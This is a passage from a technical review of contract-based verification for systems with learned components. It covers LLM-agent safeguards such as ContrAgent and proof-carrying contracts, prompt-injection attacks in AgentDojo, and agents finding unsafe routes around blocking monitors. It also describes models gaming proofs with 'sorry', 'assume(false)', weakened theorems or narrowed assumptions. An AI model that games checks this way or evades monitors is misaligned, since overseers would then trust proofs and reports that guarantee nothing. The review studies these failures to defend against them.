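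These are estimates, whereas ScenicProver gives lower limits, and some of them overstate safety. For two safety requirements on five fixed routes, simulating the route in stretches gave a higher probability of success than simulating it whole in nine of the ten cases, by up to 7.8 percentage points. The largest error for any requirement was 11.6 points. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the states in which one stretch ends and those in which simulations of the next begin.

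### Putting the probability inside the contract

In ScenicProver, a contract is either true or false of each run, and the probability describes how often it is true. Probabilistic contract theory makes the probability part of the contract. For example, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, Hampus and Nyberg consider a requirement that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours be less than 0.05.

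With contracts of this kind, a manufacturer can divide a system's allowed failure probability among its suppliers before any part exists. Suppose a system has five parts and becomes unsafe only if at least one fails. If each supplier guarantees a failure probability below 0.01 over 10,000 hours, the probability that the system becomes unsafe in that time is below 0.05, whether or not the failures are independent. Real designs are rarely this simple, because components have backups and the order and timing of failures matter. Hampus and Nyberg therefore use timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, to check whether the suppliers' specifications together refine the system's specification.

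Assumptions can be probabilistic too. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), a contract can state that some inputs follow a known probability distribution while others may take any value. A braking unit's contract could then assume a certain rate of sensor failures but allow any behaviour from the driver. Delahaye and Caillaud adapt implementation, refinement and composition to such contracts and show that engineers can still analyse reliability part by part. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* instead describes components as state machines whose probabilities represent any uncertainty in their behaviour.

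In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg list machine learning among the reasons why contracts need probabilities, along with hardware failures, communication delays and human behaviour. The theory doesn't supply these probabilities, so engineers using it for a camera network would still have to measure how often the network fails in conditions that match those in which the car will drive.

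## Can systems of language-model agents be verified part by part?

In a language-model agent, a language model decides what to do next and uses tools to act, for example by querying a database or making a payment. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds, while a separate authorisation service sets a refund limit for each order. Can engineers verify this system using a contract for each part?

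The agent is hard to verify partly because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. A contract can bound the error of the braking car's estimator because the estimator outputs a number, but the refund agent outputs text, which might promise a customer something that no declared variable records. The agent also reads text and may mistake part of a message for an instruction or a fact. For example, a customer could write "the authorisation service has approved $500", and the agent might believe it.

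Agents also share databases, files and budgets, so one agent can break another's assumption without sending it a message. Suppose the shop runs two refund agents, and each guarantees that it will refund at most $42 per order. A customer who contacts both about the same order could receive $84, although neither agent has broken its contract. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

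The number of cases grows quickly too. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 orders, and three agents can do so in about 5.6 trillion. This is state explosion again, and language models make it worse because they may respond differently each time they receive the same message.

### What a 2026 survey found

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. No approach could reject every unsafe plan while also accepting every safe one, scaling to large problems, keeping its formal symbols tied to their real meaning and leaving the agent useful.

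The most mature method is to monitor agents as they run. In one study of household agents, this reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But monitoring provides guarantees only for single steps or short periods, and blocking individual actions can achieve little. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

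The evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study.

### Contracts over tool calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid much of the difficulty with text by writing contracts about an agent's tool calls. Their system, ContrAgent, can test which tool the agent is calling, with what values, how often and after which earlier calls. Contracts combine these tests using temporal logic. The shop's two contracts could be:

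| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation service | The order record shows what the customer paid | The limit is at most what the customer paid |
| Refund agent | The limit is at most what the customer paid | No refund before a limit arrives, then at most one, no larger than the limit |

The service's guarantee discharges the agent's assumption. If the order record is correct, then:

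refund ≤ limit ≤ amount paid

The composed contract therefore assumes a correct order record and guarantees that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. If the record shows $420 for a $42 order, the contract guarantees nothing.

The service is conventional software, so engineers could prove that its code meets its contract. Nobody can prove this about the language model, so ContrAgent enforces the agent's contract from outside. It turns the assumption and the guarantee into two small state machines and updates them before each call. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. A limit on each refund would still allow two refunds of $30, so the contract above also limits the number of refunds.

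ContrAgent can't enforce every contract this way. For example, a requirement to send a confirmation after each refund is a liveness property, so no single call violates it. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which contains customer-service tasks in seven domains. Some tasks are permitted by the written procedures and others are forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025:

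| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the procedures were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, however, the same contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones. They missed the others mainly because no contract covered them, so the 98% may not carry over to other tasks.

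Another test used recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails, search results and other tool outputs. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. It used the benchmark's information about which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task. A real company would have to supply this information itself. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

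ContrAgent checks each contract separately. It can test whether contracts conflict, but Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future research. Users therefore have to derive the composed refund limit above by hand or with another tool.

### A proof with every call

A monitor can apply only rules that it can decide on the spot. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to prove that each call is safe. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. With every call it must supply a proof, written in Lean. The Airlock itself generates the statement that the agent has to prove:

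Whenever C holds in a state s that matches what the agent can see, C also holds in every state s′ that the call can lead to from s.

C is the condition that must always hold, such as "refunds on this order, including fees, total at most $42". The states s′ come from a model of the tool. They include states partway through the call and cover every response an outside service might return. The model must also allow at least one such state, since otherwise the statement would be trivially true for any call the model doesn't cover.

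Suppose the shop has refunded $30 and the agent proposes another $10. The new total would be $40, so the proof is simple arithmetic. A $20 refund would bring the total to $50, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. If the payment company might add a fee of up to $3, even the $10 refund fails, because the total could reach $43. If the first payment timed out and the agent can't see whether it went through, the proof has to cover both possibilities.

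Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds from start to finish for every agent, including a malicious one. Their key lemma is that when a tool is isolated, so that an agent can influence it only through the input to a call, anything the tool does while the agent is running could also happen with the same input and no agent running. Engineers can therefore analyse the tools once, without the agent. The proof for the braking car, which used the median of three sensor readings, similarly held for any camera network.

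The guarantee rests on seven assumptions:

- the proof checker is sound;
- the tool models cover everything that can happen during a call;
- the contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions preserve it;
- the Airlock runs as specified;
- its records match the real world;
- the formal condition captures the protection that people want;
- the agent is isolated.

None of these is about how the agent reasons, but some are about other companies. A proof can show that the Airlock records each payment before sending it, but relying on the payment company to respect the limit it receives requires evidence and trust.

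This framework supports composition only of tools. Engineers can package a set of tools with its models and proofs as a module, and a theorem shows when the proofs still hold after several modules are combined. The main condition is that using one module must not cause changes that another module's proof rules out. For example, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module's model must allow charges to arrive while its own tools are idle.

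Requirements that span modules need a further argument. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of two payment providers that share a budget. If the shop reserves at most $25 for card refunds and $17 for store credit, and neither provider exceeds its reservation, the total can't exceed $42. Dividing the limit in advance would also prevent the two refund agents from paying $84 between them.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their proofs in Lean, but they haven't evaluated the framework in practice. We therefore don't know how often agents can find the proofs it requires in time, or how much useful work they complete. The theory covers one agent under one contract.

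*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of a single agent into three checks, according to when each can be made. In its example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. Software can check whether the plan respects rest periods before the robot observes its surroundings. It needs current information to find out that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can check the robot's movements only while the robot is moving. Each check has its own contract, whose guarantee supplies the next contract's assumption. By the rule that ScenicProver also uses, if three guarantees each hold with probability at least 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. Bensalem and colleagues call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in this field.

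### Teams of reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have made more progress in composing agents that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a reward). These agents usually choose from a short list of actions, which makes their contracts easier to check.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each agent a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options. In the paper's smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The agents could be two robots at a narrow door, with 1 meaning "go". If each shield must ensure safety whatever the other robot does, it can never permit "go", so neither robot gets through. If the second robot's contract is to wait, the first robot's shield can permit "go".

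The method checks the contracts of all agents together:

1. Give each agent an obligation, and check that the obligations together imply the safety requirement on the team.
2. Model the surroundings, and keep every state in which no agent has broken its obligation.
3. Look for a list of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of them leads only to states that remain. Remove any state for which no such lists exist, and repeat until nothing changes.
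4. If the starting state remains, accept the contracts and give each agent its list of permitted actions for each state.

The agents' assumptions are allowed to be circular because step 3 checks all the obligations at once. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team then always meets the safety requirement, during training and afterwards. A learning algorithm chooses among the accepted sets of contracts according to the reward they produce, and can switch sets only between episodes.

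They tested the method on six simulated tasks, each with two or three learning agents. For a line of cars that must keep safe gaps, the search accepted 22 of 12,001 candidate sets of contracts. For a task in which agents collect food together, it accepted 390 of 4,097. In three of the six tasks, ordinary separate shields couldn't enforce the chosen requirement. In the other three, the contract shields raised the reward close to that of a central controller, though this improvement is only measured, not proved. Safety is proved, but the proof needs a finite model of the task that is exact in every respect that matters for the contracts.

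*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to divide a task among agents with different abilities. Each contract covers one or more steps and sets a time limit and a required probability of success for each. Any agent that meets a contract can take over its steps. In one test, a chess king, knight and rook had to press plates to open the gates of a maze. The king pressed its first plate in only about 1% of attempts, so the algorithm switched to another route and later gave some steps to different pieces.

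Klukas and Neary prove that a team meets the combined contract if each agent meets its own, but they only estimate from trial runs whether each agent does. At the end of training, the estimated success rates for the six steps through the maze were 0.99, 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. If these were true minimum probabilities, multiplying them shows that the team would succeed at least 96% of the time. On three other benchmarks, teams succeeded in every final test across five training runs each. In timing trials, comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time.

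Neither method transfers easily to language-model agents. A shield needs a complete list of actions and a model of their consequences. Both might be possible for a few simple tools, but not for free text. Klukas and Neary assume that only one step is under way at a time and that idle agents don't interfere with it. The two refund agents break this assumption whenever they serve the same customer at the same time.

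### Was the refund deserved?

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a $42 jacket arrived torn. The order record is correct, the service sets a limit of $42, and the agent pays a single refund of $42. Both contracts and the composed contract hold, even though the customer didn't deserve the refund. Under the Airlock, the agent could also prove that the payment keeps the total within $42.

None of these contracts covers the condition of the jacket, and no test of the tool calls could reveal it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. When they used ContrAgent to find unsafe behaviour in recorded conversations, the cases it missed depended on meaning rather than procedure.

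The shop could require a photograph and have someone judge it. Ciliberto and colleagues allow for this with an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats the expert's recorded verdict as true. The contract could then guarantee that the agent never pays unless the expert has found damage in the photograph. This rule is useful, but a customer could still send a picture of a different jacket. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that the way someone presents the evidence may influence the expert.

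As with the pedestrian in the camera image, the formal contract can refer only to a substitute for what people mean. The shop can measure how good the substitute is by investigating a random sample of paid refunds. If 95% of them were deserved and the refund limit always holds, about 95% of refunds are both deserved and within the limit. But customers may learn which photographs the expert accepts, after which the measured rate would no longer apply.

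## Can AI write the missing specifications and proofs?

Compositional verification takes a lot of skilled labour. Someone has to write a contract for every part, prove that the contracts fit together, and prove that each conventional part meets its own. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of the verification-aware programming language Dafny, illustrates the effort with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

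Language models can now do much of this work. Vin and colleagues consider ScenicProver's two case studies similarly complex, which allows a rough comparison. They wrote the Lean proofs for the braking car entirely by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes.

### Proposing and checking

A language model can write a convincing proof that is wrong, but this does no harm if a separate program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this program, called a proof checker, is small and rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again.

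Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a typical version of this loop:

1. Give the model a formal specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. Search the model's answer for known ways of cheating.
3. Insert the answer into the gaps and run the proof checker.
4. If either check fails, send the error messages back to the model and ask for a correction. Give up after a fixed number of attempts, usually five.

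For the braking car, the statement to prove could be that 30 − e is at least 25 whenever e is at most 5. If the model makes a mistake in the algebra, the checker reports it and the model tries again. If someone changes the limit on e to 6, the statement becomes false, and the model can't produce a valid proof however many times it tries.

Step 2 is necessary because proof languages include ways to skip a proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, a programmer can write "assume(false)", which makes anything after it provable.

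A model asked to prove a program correct could also replace the program with one that is easier to verify. To prevent this, *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) compares the program before and after the model's edits and rejects any change to its logic. A model could also weaken the theorem. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and checking every finished proof against them. ScenicProver protects against the same problem by generating the statements itself.

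Within a proof, however, the model can safely choose what to prove along the way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely autonomously. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote and proved everything else, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody had to judge whether these were the right theorems to prove, because the final proof would have failed if they had been too weak.

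A language model can propose the contracts between components in the same way. Suppose it proposes a limit of 1.5 m instead of 1.25 m in the neural network's contract for the crosswind car. The car could then be up to 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.25 m from the centre line, which is off the road, so the proof about the whole car fails. If the language model proposes 0.01 m, that proof succeeds, but the neural-network verifier will probably find that the network violates the contract. As in the automated search by Ivanov and colleagues for the model racing car, a bad proposal only wastes time, so a language model could safely take over work that usually needs an expert.

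### From one function to several

Bursuc and colleagues measured how often models succeed at "vericoding", writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In September 2025, the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver to find many of the proof steps, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of them. The tasks also differed somewhat between the languages.

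Models improved quickly on DafnyBench, an older set of tasks in which the model receives a program and its specification and has to add the hints that the verifier needs. The best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Banerjee and colleagues raised the score of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 16 percentage points to 86% by using better tools around it.

Most vericoding tasks involve a single function, so they do not test whether a model can write contracts that fit together. To test this, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built DafnyComp, a benchmark of 300 programs that each chain two to five functions, so that the output of each function is the input of the next. They deleted the functions' contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones that Dafny would accept.

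The models almost always failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7% of the programs with eight attempts at each, and ten of the 13 models solved 1% or less. The published results average about 1.3%, although Xu and colleagues give 3.69% in their summary. The conference version (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 100 programs with branching structures. The best model in that version solved only 2% of the chains.

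In one failure, a model had to write the contract for a function that adds up the digits of a number. The function was correct, but the model left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input. Dafny checks each call using only the called function's contract, not its code, so it could not prove that the input met this requirement, and the whole program failed verification. The braking design had the same flaw when the estimator's contract guaranteed that estimates would be accurate but not that any would arrive.

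Xu and colleagues analysed 900 failures and put 39% of them in this category. In another 22%, the code contradicted its own specification or proof. One model generated the assertion that 0 ≥ 1. In 14%, an inductive argument failed, for example because a condition on a loop did not remain true after each pass. The rest included syntax errors and timeouts.

The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that the cause lies in the architecture of today's models. Claude Sonnet 4 had written verified Dafny versions of all 300 programs, including the contracts, but it solved only 3.3% of them when it took the test. When writing the benchmark versions, it worked through each program piece by piece and could make up to ten rounds of corrections in response to the verifier's errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team kept only successful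 translations, and more than half of the attempts had failed. But it suggests that feedback from the verifier makes a large difference.

### Larger proofs in 2026

No one appears to have published DafnyComp results for the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence of what those models can do. Larger projects give better evidence. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* said it could complete many complex proof steps, but only with a human "project manager". The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed far less guidance, and its thousands of intermediate theorems had to fit together exactly.

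In another project, Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to verify ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

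The specifications came from fuzz tests that programmers had already written for these libraries. A fuzz test feeds a library many random inputs and looks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project turned each test into a statement that, for every possible input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover the compiled code running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

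Trying to prove these statements also exposed errors. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), mentions hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

"Never crashes" is a useful specification because it applies to almost any program, but an image library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. To prove more, engineers need a description of the correct result. OpenNET reports that Claude used such a description to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for that compression format. People had written that standard long before the proof, but nobody has written a comparable one for what a camera network should detect.

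### Provable but useless

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. A proof checker can establish that a statement is true, but it can't determine whether the statement is worth proving.

Suppose the braking car's estimator is off by at most 5 m in full daylight but by up to 9 m at dusk, even with a clear view. Engineers ask a language model to write a contract for the whole car and prove it. The first contract it writes assumes a clear view and a dry road. The proof fails because at dusk the car may start braking with just over 21 m left and hit the obstacle at almost 8 m/s.

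The model then adds "full daylight and perfect weather" to the assumption. The proof now succeeds, and the checker correctly accepts it. But the car is as dangerous as before, because the new contract doesn't cover dusk.

Software can catch some bad assumptions. A solver can detect an assumption that can never be true, such as a speed both above 20 m/s and below 15 m/s. An assumption of perfect weather would pass this test because perfect weather sometimes occurs. A refinement check would reject it if the engineers had already written a contract that assumes only a clear view and a dry road, since the model's contract assumes more. Engineers can also measure how often the assumption holds.

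Models can write assumptions that exclude valid inputs. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming, the input k could be at most the number of distinct elements in a list. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote an assumption that k must be strictly smaller than that number, which excluded the valid case where the two are equal. A test case exposed the error.

A guarantee can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification is called "MaxCorrect" but requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny accepts the function even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

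Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of short tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any guarantee about their results. For the rest, Dafny had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. A high acceptance rate can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. The example in the prompt also had no guarantee about its results, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was unable to write one.

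The team's method requires every component to have a guarantee that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the fully verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 15% in another failed hidden tests. Errors in translation or in the tests may have caused some of these failures.

A stricter check turns the guarantee into a program and tests whether it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that passed both verification and the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed this check and a similar one for their assumptions. Most of the proofs therefore did not establish the full requirement, even though the programs gave the right answers in tests.

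Models do better on simpler problems. In a 2026 study summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring accepted 81.3%. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a specification is good. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the bottleneck for progress in the field.

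### What this changes for learned components

With AI, it takes much less work to check the design and to write proofs about controllers, filters and other conventional parts. AI can also propose the contracts that link the parts. A small team could therefore attempt designs that previously needed specialists, and repeat the proofs whenever a part changes.

AI-written proofs help much less with the learned component itself. If Claude Code had also written the proofs for ScenicProver's braking car, the team would have saved a lot of time, but the proofs would still have covered only 35% of scenes and relied on sensor guarantees that the simulations cast doubt on.

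Proving that a camera network meets its 5 m limit also requires a description of the images the camera can produce. An AI could help write one, for example by suggesting conditions that the engineers forgot, such as dusk or a white truck against a bright sky. But no proof checker can confirm that the description is complete, so engineers would still have to compare it with what happens on real roads.

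## What else would a complete tool chain need?

Different research groups built the tools described so far, and few of the tools exchange results. To verify the braking car, engineers might derive the estimator's 5 m limit in Pacti, verify a neural controller with α,β-CROWN, prove the rest in Rocq and test the sensors in ScenicProver. They would have to transfer statements between tools, often by hand, and trust each tool's results. They would also have to work out which checks to repeat whenever a part changed, and check whether their assumptions still held while the car was driving.

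### A shared format for queries

VNN-LIB is the standard file format for queries to neural-network verifiers. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a widely used format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious faults in the first version of VNN-LIB. That version had no precise grammar, so developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. A query could mention only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, engineers had to merge them into one file, so they did not verify the files they deployed.

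In version 2.0, a query first declares one or more networks and their inputs and outputs. It then lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the crosswind car, these are the permitted range of the rescaled readings and the two inequalities that describe a violation. If no pair of readings meets these conditions, the network satisfies its contract.

A query can also use two copies of one network to compare two runs, for example to check whether a distance estimator ever gives a smaller estimate for a more distant obstacle.

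Every number in a query now has a type. An engineer can ask about the 32-bit arithmetic that the deployed network uses, or choose the type "real", which lets the verifier calculate as if the network used exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues warn that answers based on real numbers may be wrong for the deployed network, but they included the type because many existing verifiers work this way.

Roy and colleagues also gave the VNN-LIB query language a precise mathematical meaning and formalised it in Agda. However, ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes. A working group started writing one for part of the format in 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list the definitions VNN-LIB needs from a network format and define everything else in terms of them. The meaning of a query will be fully precise only when someone supplies those definitions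 for ONNX.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a version in the new format. The verifiers could read most of these files and used the old format for the rest. The organisers want to use only the new format next year.

The new format can express products of variables, such as the v² in the cruise-control contract. But Daggitt and colleagues report that NCubeV and similar verifiers do not support the format yet, so Vehicle is still limited to linear contracts.

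VNN-LIB also covers only the network. OCRA, AGREE and Pacti each have their own contract language, so an engineer who derives a limit in Pacti still has to rewrite it for the network verifier. Vehicle removes this rewriting between the verifier and the theorem prover, but not between either of them and the three design tools.

### Proofs that another program can check

The theorem provers connected to Vehicle accept the verifier's answer without checking it. They would not have to if the verifier produced a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

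The tiny network from the section on verifiers shows how this works. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, so a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these inequalities:

x₁ ≤ 1

−x₂ ≤ 0

1.5 < x₁ − x₂

Adding them and cancelling x₁ and x₂ gives 1.5 < 1, which is impossible. The certificate for this case only has to list the inequalities and a multiplier for each, here 1. The other case is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. A checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that each sum gives a contradiction. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier has already done the hard part, which is finding the multipliers.

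For a larger network, the certificate is a tree that splits into cases at each branching and has a contradiction of this kind at each leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the tree can also contain lemmas that tighten a bound. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is never above 0, its output is never above 0 either.

Marabou can produce such trees. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that it produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with over 1.46 million leaves in total. In the original experiments, reported in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker rejected only 77 leaves, probably because of rounding, but they were spread over 16 certificates, or about one in seven. A separate SMT solver confirmed those 77 leaves, so Marabou's answers were correct, but a theorem prover would still have had to reject the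 16 proofs.

The checker can be wrong too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement, Imarabou, implemented in Imandra, one of the four provers that Vehicle supports. Imarabou relies on theorems proved in Imandra to show that a certificate establishes a contradiction.

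The size of the tree is a harder problem, because it grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. Certificates for the strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, are also less developed. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a library that uses Lean to check bounds calculated by outside verifiers, without trusting those verifiers, but its reimplementation of the full α,β-CROWN method in Lean was still under way. No standard certificate format exists, so each verifier may need its own checker. Roy and colleagues have received proposals for a standard format.

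Daggitt and colleagues expect certificates to fit into Vehicle easily. In Isabelle, for example, a checked certificate would prove the assumption that the network meets its contract.

Until then, developers have to look for faulty verifiers by testing. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong, but one that passes may still give a false proof for another network.

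Even counterexamples caused disputes, because earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting ones that slightly violated the query's conditions. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

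### What survives when the network changes

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the braking car's camera network. The proof that the contracts add up still holds, but other evidence may not:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that the contracts imply the requirement on the car | Still valid |
| Proof that the controller's code meets its contract | Still valid |
| Verifier's proof about the network | Run the query again |
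| Measured error rate of the network | Measure it again |
| Test results for other parts | Valid only if the new network leads the car into the same situations as often as before |
| Warning thresholds chosen by testing the old network | Test them again |

The first row depends on the contract keeping its meaning. Zheng and colleagues want contracts to cover units, coordinate systems, the list of possible labels and the treatment of unknown objects. If the new network adds the label "scooter" and the path predictor has no rule for scooters, the two parts are incompatible, even if the new network is more accurate. If these all stay the same and the new component meets the old contract, they say engineers need not necessarily re-verify the whole system. However, they say the field still needs to develop the theory of partial rechecking.

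A verifier can sometimes compare the new network with the old one instead of starting from scratch. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users declare in a query that two networks have the same structure but different weights, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one when it analyses the other. Suppose the old network for the crosswind car always kept |c + 2s′ − s| below 1 m, and its contract requires it to stay below 1.25 m. If the verifier proves that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.2 m, the new network stays below 1.2 m and meets the contract. This comparison is most useful for small changes, such as rounding the weights to fit a cheaper chip. Networks trained separately may differ too much for such a bound to help.

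A tool chain for learned components would need to identify which evidence must be redone after a change, as build tools do for compiled files. Vehicle's hash check does this for one link, and ScenicProver's assurance case lists what each figure depends on, but a complete record would also have to cover the test conditions and the thresholds.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A proof doesn't cover what happens after its assumptions fail. A runtime monitor can detect some of these failures, but the system then needs a safe way to respond. The Simplex architecture provides one. A capable controller, which may contain learned parts, normally operates the system. The monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects that a required condition no longer holds. This second controller can be less capable, and might only stop a car or make a drone hover.

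Suppose a learned planner drives the car at a constant 20 m/s and the verified fallback is full braking. The monitor must then switch to braking when the estimated distance falls to 32 m, the same rule the original controller followed. If the monitor took another 0.5 s to decide, the car would travel 10 m further before braking, and the threshold would have to rise to 42 m.

This rule relies on the estimator's 5 m error limit. The monitor has no access to the true distance, so it cannot check that limit directly and can only look for signs of a violation. On a steady approach, the true distance falls by 2 m between checks. If every error is at most 5 m in either direction, the estimate can rise by at most 8 m or fall by at most 12 m between checks. A larger change means that at least one estimate violated the contract. If a radar has the same error limit as the camera, their readings should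 also never differ by more than 10 m.

These tests miss steady errors. If the camera always overestimates by 9 m at dusk, its estimates still fall by 2 m each time. The comparison with the radar may miss the error too, because the readings differ by more than 10 m only if the radar reads more than 1 m low. A light sensor could detect dusk, but engineers would add one only if they already knew that dusk matters.

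Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions are impossible to monitor because they depend on hidden physical states or future events, or take too long to evaluate. For the rest, tests can help engineers choose a threshold, such as how uncertain the network may be before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues stress that choosing a threshold this way does not give a formal guarantee.

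An imperfect monitor can still reduce risk considerably. Suppose the assumptions fail on one trip in 1,000, the monitor notices 90% of these failures in time, and the fallback then keeps the car safe in 95% of cases. The share of trips without protection is:

0.001 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.000145

This is about one trip in 6,900. But all three figures have to come from measurements, and the first is the hardest to measure because some failures have causes nobody has thought of.

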